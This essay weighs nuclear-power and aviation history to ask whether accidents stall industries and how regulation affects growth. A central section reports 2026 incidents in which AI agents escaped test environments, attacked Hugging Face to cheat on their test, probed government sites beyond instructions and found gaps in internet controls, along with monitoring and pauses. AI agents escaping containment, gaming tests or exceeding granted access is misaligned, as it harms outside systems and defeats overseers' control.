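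The table also suggests why Csereklyei found such a strong effect in the United States. She counted construction starts, which come years after orders. Utilities were still receiving permits in 1977 and 1978 for reactors they had ordered during the boom, so construction seems to continue normally until 1979 and then stop abruptly. By then, there were few recent orders left to build.

Three Mile Island could still have harmed the nuclear industry in ways that the order figures do not show. Utilities cancelled 71 more reactors from 1979 onwards, and they might have finished some of those without the accident. The accident may also have prevented a recovery, since no American plant began construction between then and 2009.

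Nuclear electricity, however, kept growing. American output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, from 255 to 577 billion kilowatt-hours, as utilities finished the plants they had not cancelled. Even Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, ran until 2019.

### Demand, interest and cost

Utilities had ordered reactors expecting demand to grow faster than it did. Koomey and Hultman show that American electricity demand grew about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and about 3% a year from the late 1970s, after oil prices had jumped. Over ten years, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 3% growth raises it by about a third. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak times. They had 35% more in 1975, and between 30% and 41% more in every year to 1984.

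Utilities also had financial problems before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to an official 1974 report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, they deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of that year because their finances were worsening and they expected less demand.

Interest rates are a poorer explanation for the collapse of orders, since they peaked at around 20% only in about 1980. They do help to explain the later cancellations, because high interest makes delay far more expensive. Suppose a utility spends its budget evenly over *n* years and pays interest at a rate *r* until the plant opens. For every dollar of budget it ends up owing

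(*e*^(*rn*) − 1)/(*rn*)

dollars. If interest is 5%, stretching construction from five years to ten raises the debt from $1.14 to $1.30. If interest is 15%, the same delay raises it from $1.49 to $2.32. An accident that led regulators to slow construction would therefore have cost utilities about five times as much at 1980's interest rates as in a calmer decade. This is also why nobody can say what share of the damage was due to the accident and what share to interest rates.

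Csereklyei did test real interest rates and inflation, and found that neither had a significant effect on American construction, while Three Mile Island still did. But the data are 45 annual observations from one country, and the variable for the accident covers every year from 1979 to 2009, so its estimated effect will include the effects of almost anything else that changed around 1979. One such change was a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. Under the competition that followed, investors had to bear cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

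Koomey and Hultman conclude that these other causes together affected new orders more than the accident did, but that probably nobody will ever know the exact split. Their case is convincing for the 1970s. Weak demand may also explain part of the long gap in building that followed, since demand growth slowed further, to about 1% a year by 2008.

### Was it regulation?

Critics of caution draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Crawford, for example, complains that concern for safety stunted the industry. On this view, the accidents did little harm by themselves, and regulators made a good technology too expensive to compete.

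The best evidence for it comes from comparing countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. If rising costs were inevitable, they should have risen everywhere. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, published under the same title, says that costs and building times "explode" for the American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Those plants made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

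*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one standard American design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. (The match with CNAS's 72% is a coincidence.) According to the government database the paper used, the rise began with the proliferation of safety rules, as engineers kept changing designs to meet new requirements, crews had to redo finished work, and managers became preoccupied with inspections.

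That strongly supports the critics, but the same study found causes that have little to do with safety. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the rise. Workers on recent plants have been up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected. A cheap plant was also still possible under the new rules. The Breakthrough Institute's own summary mentions St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction when the accident happened and took only six years to build, at about $3,100 per kilowatt.

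Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticize the comparison between countries in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. South Korea's figures come from its nuclear utility, and no independent body has audited them. The French figures leave out interest and some engineering costs. Including them would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. Costs have risen since the 1970s in nearly every other country studied. These objections cast doubt on the reported fall in Korean costs, but they do not show that American costs were normal.

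France and South Korea differed from the United States in much more than the strictness of their rules. France relied on a few suppliers and built on a large scale. By the mid-1980s nuclear plants were producing 65–70% of its electricity, and it stopped building largely because it had enough plants. One South Korean company designs, builds and runs all the country's reactors. American utilities ordered many different designs, each needing its own licence, and sometimes began construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A new rule costs far more when it takes effect during construction, and more still when engineers must apply it separately to dozens of different plants.

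Supporters of the backlash claim can reply that the accident caused many of the rules. This is a good reply for the years after 1979, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler agree that Three Mile Island raised costs through new requirements and longer construction. Both sides then accept that an accident leads to rules and that the rules raise costs, but safety advocates want to prevent the accident, while accelerationists want lawmakers to stay calm after it.

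The reply does not work for the years before 1979, when costs were rising and orders had collapsed without a major accident. If regulation was to blame then, Three Mile Island did not cause that regulation. Koomey and Hultman argue that some of the later rules were a proper response to a dangerous failure. If so, the accident exposed a cost that the industry had been leaving out of its prices, and preventing the accident would only have hidden that cost for longer. The backlash claim is about the size of the overreaction, which remains unknown because none of these studies separates the necessary rules from the needless ones.

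### Countries that voted to stop

The evidence for the backlash claim is stronger in Europe, where some governments stopped nuclear power by political decision. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* describes how Sweden voted to phase out nuclear energy a year after Three Mile Island, and how Italy halted its programme after a 1987 referendum prompted by Chernobyl. Italy closed all four of its plants. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all 17 of its reactors. Cost and demand cannot explain the timing of these decisions.

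Even so, the votes did not always have their intended effect. Sweden was supposed to finish its phase-out by 2010, but about two-thirds of its reactors were still running at the end of that year. Finland stopped building and then started again in 2005. Csereklyei found no relation between how long Chernobyl's effect lasted in a country and how far its capital was from the plant, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than exposure to the fallout. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 working reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019.

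### What carries over to AI

A nuclear plant requires an enormous investment and earns nothing until regulators let it open. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were expected to cost $14 billion, but by 2020 the estimate had risen to $25 billion. AI companies can sell a model as soon as they have trained it, so a new rule might lose them weeks or months of sales, whereas it made utilities pay years of interest. But the AI industry also depends on patient investors. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Anthropic has yet to make a net profit and has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. An accident that scared off lenders could hurt such a company before any legislature acted.

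Reactors also need sites, and people who live nearby can object. An AI model, by contrast, can serve customers in a country that would never have allowed anyone to train it there. But data centres have neighbours too, and they already attract much of the American hostility to AI. If a backlash resembled the nuclear one, it would probably begin with disputes over planning permission.

A utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal or gas instead, and its customers would not notice the difference. AI has no such close substitute. The nearest replacement for one company's model is another company's, perhaps a foreign one, and the alternative to AI in general is often to pay a person. This makes a country less likely to give up AI the way Italy gave up nuclear power, and a backlash more likely to move business from one supplier to another. CNAS fears both a general stall and losing ground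 to China, and this reasoning supports the second fear more than the first.

AI has also spread much faster than nuclear power did. Two decades after the first commercial reactors, nuclear power supplied 11% of American electricity, whereas about half of American adults were using chatbots little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Having so many users would make a ban unpopular, but it would also expose them all to the same flaw at once. The kind of valve that failed at Three Mile Island had also failed eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers there asked for a warning to go to similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy. That lost warning is a better argument for CNAS's incident reports than its statistics are, and it holds whether or not accidents cause backlashes.

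The nuclear record also shows that public alarm can be out of proportion to harm. Three Mile Island injured almost nobody but frightened the country, while coal, which does far more harm per unit of electricity, caused no comparable alarm. This may be because people saw nuclear risks as both dreadful and unknown, as the psychologist Paul Slovic found. Many people could see AI the same way. A company that cared only about avoiding a backlash would guard against the accidents that made the worst headlines and could neglect slower or less visible harm, even if it hurt more people.

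In March 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, CNAS wrote that AI had not yet caused significant and widespread harm. The accidents it had in mind, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, would leave most people alive to react. Chernobyl did too, and engineers afterwards fitted the remaining reactors of its type with extra neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems. The headline of Kennedy's article uses "Chernobyl" to refer to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer she interviewed, thinks there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI will exterminate humanity. Nobody would be left to pass a law or cancel an order, so the case for preventing extinction can't rest on fear of a backlash.

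## Have the AI incidents of 2026 stalled the industry?

The backlash claim had its first test on AI itself in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking skill had left their isolated test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to work out how to cheat on their test (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The damage was small. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, which Hugging Face then revoked.

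Anthropic then searched its records and found three similar incidents, and Meta reported one on August 6. On September 25, OpenAI said that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions.

If accidents like these stall an industry, we would expect people to use AI less, investors to commit less money to it, and governments and local communities to refuse permission to build. None of this had clearly happened by early December, though the evidence on each point is thin.

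### Use, money and opinion

Seven weeks after the disclosure, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers were using its new model, Astra, so heavily that the company was short of computing power. This suggests that customers were not abandoning OpenAI in large numbers. But the freeze doesn't show how the total number of users changed after July, and people who pay $200 for a chatbot are probably the least likely to be scared off. Occasional users could have been leaving at the same time.

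CNAS cited a projection that leading American companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. It published that figure only six days after the disclosure, so the figure effectively reflects expectations from before it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. Such plans suggest confidence, but they don't show what investors would have paid without the incidents. Spending also reacts slowly. American utilities kept starting reactors for years after they had almost stopped ordering them, and data centres going up in late 2026 similarly reflect decisions made before July. New commitments would be a better measure of how the incidents affected investment.

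Public opinion is the only measure for which the same pollster asked the same question before and after OpenAI's second round of bad news. In the Navigator Research polls, net opinion of AI rose from minus 9 points in early September to plus 1 in early October, though sampling error may account for some of the change. Both polls came after the first disclosure in July, so they cannot show whether it harmed public opinion. Pew's June survey would be a good baseline for that if Pew repeated its question about concern and excitement.

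Opinion moved much further after Three Mile Island, when support for building more nuclear plants fell by about 15 points almost at once.

### Permission to build

US officials first responded by seeking information. On August 3, the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity called in Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described the federal review of new models as voluntary. In September, just after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

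CNAS wants more than this, but none of its proposals would stop a company from building AI. It asks for mandatory reports of AI incidents, federal oversight of powerful models that companies use only internally, and a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body of experts on advanced AI. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million. If Congress did all this, the accident would have led to new law without stalling the industry. People who predict a backlash tend to overlook that outcome because they assume frightened lawmakers will overreact.

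Local governments can also refuse permission for data centres. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei's warnings for some of the hostility to these projects. Fear of AI may contribute, but residents also have other reasons to object, such as electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. Much of the wider hostility to AI, including the fear for jobs, also predates the incidents. A council that turned down a data centre in the autumn may have been acting on any of these concerns. Counting its decision as a reaction to the incidents would require evidence that refusals became more common after July and that people gave safety as one of their reasons.

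Safety work cannot prevent a backlash over jobs or electricity. Keeping a model from leaving its test environment does not reduce the power it uses. Better safety could even increase fears about jobs, because an agent that can work unsupervised threatens a bookkeeper's job more than one that needs constant watching. If local anger over electricity bills halts construction, the industry will have stalled for a reason that preventing accidents could not have fixed.

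### What the accident cost OpenAI

The clearest delay caused by the incidents is one that OpenAI imposed on itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

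A month later, on September 20, OpenAI had to stop again after an agent in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives October 1 as the end of the pause. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents.

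Monitoring may reduce output more than the pauses in the long run. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, those models could do about 83% (1/1.2) as much work as before while the monitoring continues.

Safety advocates can fairly attribute much of this to weak safety. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was already monitoring many of its training runs but had not switched the monitors on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. More tellingly, one of its teams had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late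 May, but the leaders who dealt with the resulting trouble in early July did not grasp the observation's significance. The warning about Three Mile Island's valve got lost in much the same way. Following up the May observation would surely have set training back by less than two weeks.

An accelerationist could blame the pauses on caution, since the attack did not physically prevent OpenAI from continuing. A second reason for OpenAI's August pause was early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, which would have called for tighter security even if no agent had misbehaved. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, longer than OpenAI's two pauses together, and said that no incident had caused the delay. Incidents therefore account for only part of the time lost to safety in 2026, and nobody outside the companies can say how much.

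Either way, the pauses were short. Astra, one of the two reasons for the first pause, was on sale and overloaded with customers by September 11.

The pauses are also poor evidence for the backlash claim, since neither voters nor legislators forced OpenAI to stop. The pressure came partly from inside the industry. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking the government to help create a way to slow development if necessary, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. AI companies may well respond to their own researchers sooner than to Congress, because researchers can resign at any time.

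### Which accidents lead to laws

Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody and still changed American nuclear regulation, so the amount of harm an accident causes cannot be what determines whether regulation changes. Several earlier reactor accidents in the United States attracted much less attention, although some killed people.

AI has a similar case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of victims of domestic violence. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this the biggest warning yet and says that hardly anyone noticed. It suggests that the OpenAI incident got more attention because it made a better story and because the companies themselves told the public that it mattered. Both explanations are plausible, but the victims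 in Mexico also do not vote in American elections, and a human criminal directed that attack, which made it easier to see as ordinary crime.

Fiction certainly added to the impact of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened less than two weeks earlier. Television then gave the accident 40% of its evening news coverage in the first week. Films about machines escaping human control have prepared audiences for an AI accident for decades, and one founder told Axios that the events of summer 2026 were "sci-fi stuff".

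Contradictory statements made the public angrier. A spokesman for the plant's owner said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the regulator said there was one. OpenAI has mostly avoided this mistake. It published a long account of what went wrong and gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, though it kept the right to redact their report. But it is still vulnerable. Its own alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. In September, the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, and OpenAI did not confirm it. A company that denied such a report, only for it to prove true, would repeat the plant owner's mistake.

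Public alarm also needs organised allies to become law. American opponents of nuclear power joined forces with the environmental movement and the movement against nuclear weapons, both much larger than their own. Support for nuclear power was about as high in Germany as in France, but German opponents eventually had the Green Party on their side, while French opponents had no party behind them and failed to stop construction. The obvious allies for people worried about AI accidents are people worried about jobs and electricity. The two backlashes could therefore merge politically despite their different causes, and the resulting laws might do more to protect wages than to keep AI agents inside test environments.

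It also helps to have a bill already drafted. On June 25, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to require reports of AI incidents. Without good proposals, a legislature can act and achieve little. After Three Mile Island, the government reorganised the nuclear regulator, but the regulator continued to miss inspections, and the industry's own informal rules did more for safety.

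All this evidence comes from one accident and a handful of countries, so it can suggest which features to look for but cannot show how much each one matters.

### Why a small accident proves little

Someone who believes the backlash claim and someone who doubts it would both have expected the industry to survive the summer of 2026. Suppose the believer gives a minor incident a 10% chance of stalling the industry and a disaster an 80% chance, while the doubter says 2% and 10%. (The numbers are invented.) A neutral observer who starts at even odds between them and then sees a minor incident pass without a stall should lower the believer's chance of being right from 50% to

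0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48%.

If a disaster did not stall the industry, the same calculation would give 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 18%. The incidents of 2026 therefore count slightly against the claim, and a large accident would provide far more evidence about it.

OpenAI's disclosure is also less than five months old, and a backlash can take longer than that to develop. Sweden voted to phase out nuclear power a year after Three Mile Island. American support for nuclear power partly recovered within a few months of the accident, then fell again when a public report brought the accident back into the news.

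The reaction to the AI incidents of 2026 was probably milder than the reaction to Three Mile Island because fewer people felt personally threatened. Families near the plant believed they were in danger and fled with their children, whereas few people outside the AI industry had any reason to fear for themselves when a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The absence of deaths alone can't explain the difference, because nobody died at Three Mile Island either.

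## Did safety regulation help commercial aviation grow?

Commercial aviation frightened people, as did nuclear power, the usual example of an industry held back by fear. Aviation's early leaders asked for federal safety rules, arguing that the business could not grow without them. The rules came when the industry was still very small, and American airlines now carry more than 900 million passengers a year.

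### An industry that wanted a regulator

In the early 1920s an American needed no federal licence to build an aeroplane, fly it or sell rides in it. Congress changed this with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, Congress acted at the urging of aviation leaders, who thought the aeroplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal regulation. The FAA has an interest in that account, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also reports that many of these leaders wanted regulation to give the public confidence. Opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave regulation to the states.

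Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, offers a model that helps to explain why a careful airline might want rules. An airline's expected safety cost per flight is

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*,

where *S* is the probability that the flight does not crash, *e*(*S*) is what the airline spends on prevention, and *D* is what a crash would cost it. The cheapest policy is to add prevention until a little more of it costs as much as it saves in expected crash losses. Many passengers would pay for more safety than that if they could see it. But crashes are so rare that passengers can hardly tell one ordinary airline from another, so an airline that spends more cannot charge more. A careless airline, meanwhile, can charge the normal fare for years before its luck runs out. A rule that binds everyone stops it from profiting at the expense of careful rivals.

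The airlines may also have had a less admirable reason to support safety rules, since such rules drive out cheap competitors. Savage points out that a minimum safety standard prices out some travellers, including some who would knowingly have accepted more risk for a lower fare.

### How the system works

The 1926 act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy, marking out airways and investigating accidents, according to the FAA, so the department had to judge its own work. When an airliner crashed in Missouri in 1935, killing US Senator Bronson Cutting, the department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. Congress gave investigations to a separate board in 1938. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent since 1975, now conducts them. It establishes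 the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, including to the regulator, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone.

The regulator took something like its present form after a series of mid-air collisions. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and in the spring of 1958 military jets hit airliners twice within a month. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency that August and put civil and military traffic under one system of control. (The word "Administration" replaced "Agency" in 1967.)

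A manufacturer must now get the agency's approval for an aircraft's design and then for the factory's ability to build matching copies. Each aircraft needs its own certificate, and so does the airline that flies it. Pilots need licences, medical examinations and regular skill checks.

Confidential reporting came last. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. NASA collects the reports because few pilots would admit mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences. The FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional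 violations reported within ten days.

Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that records already showed more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners there over about three years.

### Safety and traffic rose together

American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, 400,000 in 1930, 58 million in 1960, 297 million in 1980 and 926 million in 2019. In 1930, roughly 28 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles flown on domestic routes. By 1950, the rate had fallen to about one. Accidents on American airlines killed two passengers in the 2010s.

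We can infer little about the effect of regulation from aviation's early growth, because too much else happened at once. A 1925 law let private airlines carry mail under contract, which the FAA says gave struggling carriers a boost. Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927 and made flying fashionable. To isolate the effect of the 1926 act, a researcher would need a similar country with the same mail contracts and public enthusiasm for flying but no safety rules.

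Later decades have the same problem. Jet engines, which American airlines began using in 1958, made planes faster and were far more reliable than piston engines, so they raised traffic and cut accidents at the same time. Rising incomes also led people to fly more.

In 1978 Congress stopped controlling fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36% lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78, although many people had expected airlines to compete by neglecting maintenance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts fatal accidents at 6.3 a year before the change and 3.8 after it, even though air travel increased. A good part of the industry's growth therefore followed the removal of rules on fares and routes. Accelerationists and safety advocates can both cite the episode, because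 deregulation brought cheap flights while safety regulation remained in force.

Moses and Savage also report that accidents on small commuter airlines fell dramatically in the decade after the government tightened the rules for those airlines, despite a bad year in 1987. This suggests the rules made flying safer, but it doesn't show whether they attracted more passengers.

Part of the airlines' case holds despite these doubts. Aviation had to become far safer to reach its present size, whether regulators, engineers or the airlines deserve the credit. American airlines now fly about a trillion passenger-miles a year. At the death rate of 1930, that much flying would kill some 280,000 passengers annually, about seven times as many people as die on American roads. The public would not tolerate that many deaths, and few passengers would buy tickets.

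### Passengers forgive quickly

If passengers abandoned unsafe airlines, the market could enforce safety with little help from government. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, so their main remaining fear should be losing customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand expected without them. They found little or no loss before fare deregulation and only weak evidence of a loss afterwards. Savage puts their estimate of the loss at 10–15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's.

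Passengers can also return to an aircraft model soon after a fatal crash. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people, and the FAA grounded the model for about a month. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, used airlines' market shares to test whether travellers were avoiding the DC-10, and detected no avoidance less than a year after the crash.

In *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang (2020) found no significant avoidance of the aircraft after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Zhang counted occupied seats on airline seat maps for flights due to switch to the MAX, on one American Airlines route and one Air Canada route. By contrast, in a Bank of America survey that Zhang cites, only a fifth of travellers would fly on the MAX as soon as it returned, and more than two-thirds meant to wait at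 least six months or never fly on it. Zhang's study is small and dates from early in the pandemic, when few people were booking flights. Many passengers may also not have known which aircraft they had booked.

Some evidence suggests that travellers do care about safety. In 2018 debris from an exploding engine killed a passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight. The airline estimated that the accident cost it $100 million in revenue, according to INFORMS (2020). That was about half a percent of its revenue for the year. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, use of the travel site Kayak's filter for MAX aircraft rose fifteenfold, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, which doesn't report how many people used it. But probably too few travellers care enough to make an airline spend much more on safety. Americans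 who distrust chatbots but use them anyway are behaving similarly.

### What the 737 MAX cost Boeing

In both MAX crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States. In January 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing put the cost at about $18 billion. New Haven Biz later reported a total of $20.7 billion, of which $8.6 billion was compensation to airlines for grounded planes and most of the rest was extra production cost.

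That bill came from the grounding, which regulators had the power to impose, and had little to do with passengers' fear. A regulator, not customers, also stopped Cruise's robotaxis. A credible threat of grounding gives a firm a much stronger reason to spend on safety than a month of nervous passengers does.

But the FAA had also certified the MAX. It had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand what the software could do. Certification that relies on a manufacturer's account of its product can give the public unwarranted confidence.

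Boeing survived, partly because the market has only one other large supplier. Chokshi (2026), in *Após crises sucessivas, a Boeing tenta virar a página*, reports that the company opened another production line to meet strong demand for the MAX, though it still trails Airbus in orders. Boeing (2026) announced in October that its total backlog had reached a record $745 billion, including more than 6,300 commercial aircraft, but it still lost money that quarter.

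### Does one firm's accident hurt the others?

Aviation researchers have used share prices to test whether an accident harms the whole industry, as the backlash claim requires. The answer seems to depend on the size of the accident. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found that rival airlines gained passengers who switched from the airline that crashed but lost some who flew less. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters.

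Boeing's troubles in early 2024 fit the pattern. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight incidents in which nobody died. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airline shares showed no clear effect overall, but shares in airlines with many Boeing aircraft fell.

If AI follows aviation here, a company may profit from a competitor's small accident and has no commercial reason to help prevent it, while only a disaster would hurt the whole industry. This is a better argument for common rules than for relying on the industry's fear of a backlash.

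However, share prices reflect what investors expect, and passengers tend to come back. In Taiwan, according to Savage, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost 5%. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events* examined 443 airlines and concluded that only events as exceptional as the September 11, 2001 attacks measurably reduce international air traffic, and only slightly. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), from the airlines' trade association, IATA, describes research that found a permanent loss of American air travel, which it attributes to the attacks and the security measures that followed. To the extent that airport security queues kept people from flying, the reaction to the attacks did lasting damage of its own, as the backlash claim predicts.

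### The aircraft that people stopped building

Deliveries of private aircraft from American factories fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known manufacturer, stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology, argues that personal flying machines were technically within reach decades ago, and that regulation, liability and a growing hostility to energy use stopped them.

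Liability clearly mattered. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over the design of small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed making small planes. But deliveries never came near their old peak, so liability cannot explain the whole decline. Interest rates near 20% around 1980 hurt aircraft buyers as well as reactor builders, and fuel had become expensive. Planes from the boom years also lasted for decades and competed with new ones.

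Home-built aircraft provide a partial test of Hall's view, since hobbyists can build and fly them without the full certification that factory models need. Home-building flourished while the factories declined, which supports him. But home-built aircraft were also more dangerous. They made up about a tenth of the American private fleet in 2011 and had about a fifth of its fatal accidents, according to the NTSB.

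Even factory-built private planes have roughly one fatal accident for every 100,000 hours flown. At that rate, 100 million Americans each flying 200 hours a year would have 200,000 fatal accidents a year. Personal flight on the scale Hall imagines would therefore have needed enormous improvements in safety. Hall's best reply is that a large, lightly regulated industry would have made those improvements, whereas expensive certification kept old engines and instruments in production long after better ones existed. That may be true, but there is no way to test it directly.

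Supersonic travel is a clearer case of a rule that closed a market. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over American land. The ban did not end America's own supersonic airliner project, which Congress had stopped funding in 1971. The rule was meant to prevent noise, not accidents, but it limited speed. A supersonic aircraft without a loud boom would still have been banned over land, so for half a century engineers had little reason to develop one. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban.

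Safety rules can also cause deaths by raising fares, which leads some people to drive instead of fly. The Cato Institute calculates that driving is more than 100 times as dangerous as flying, mile for mile. Suppose a new rule raises fares enough to move 1% of air travel onto the roads. At a ratio of 100, the extra road deaths would equal all the deaths that flying used to cause, so the rule would have to make flying perfectly safe to keep total deaths from rising. Conversely, a rule that reassured enough people to move the same amount of travel from the roads to the air would save lives even if it prevented no plane crashes.

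### An FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws because, he writes, nobody knew well enough what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

Under his plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party. They would cover four risks:

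- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei called Trump's recent executive order on AI a step in the same direction.

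Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The airlines of 1926 were open to the same suspicion. Their example shows that a company can gain from a good rule, so the suspicion cannot settle whether a rule is good.

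Amodei makes a narrower claim than the aviation leaders did. He accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and he defends it mainly as protection against large numbers of deaths. In the same essay, he also wants drug regulators to move faster so they don't delay treatments that AI discovers.

### What would a certificate certify?

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than about one per billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such reasoning can go wrong, since its software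 could act on one sensor's reading without checking it against a second.

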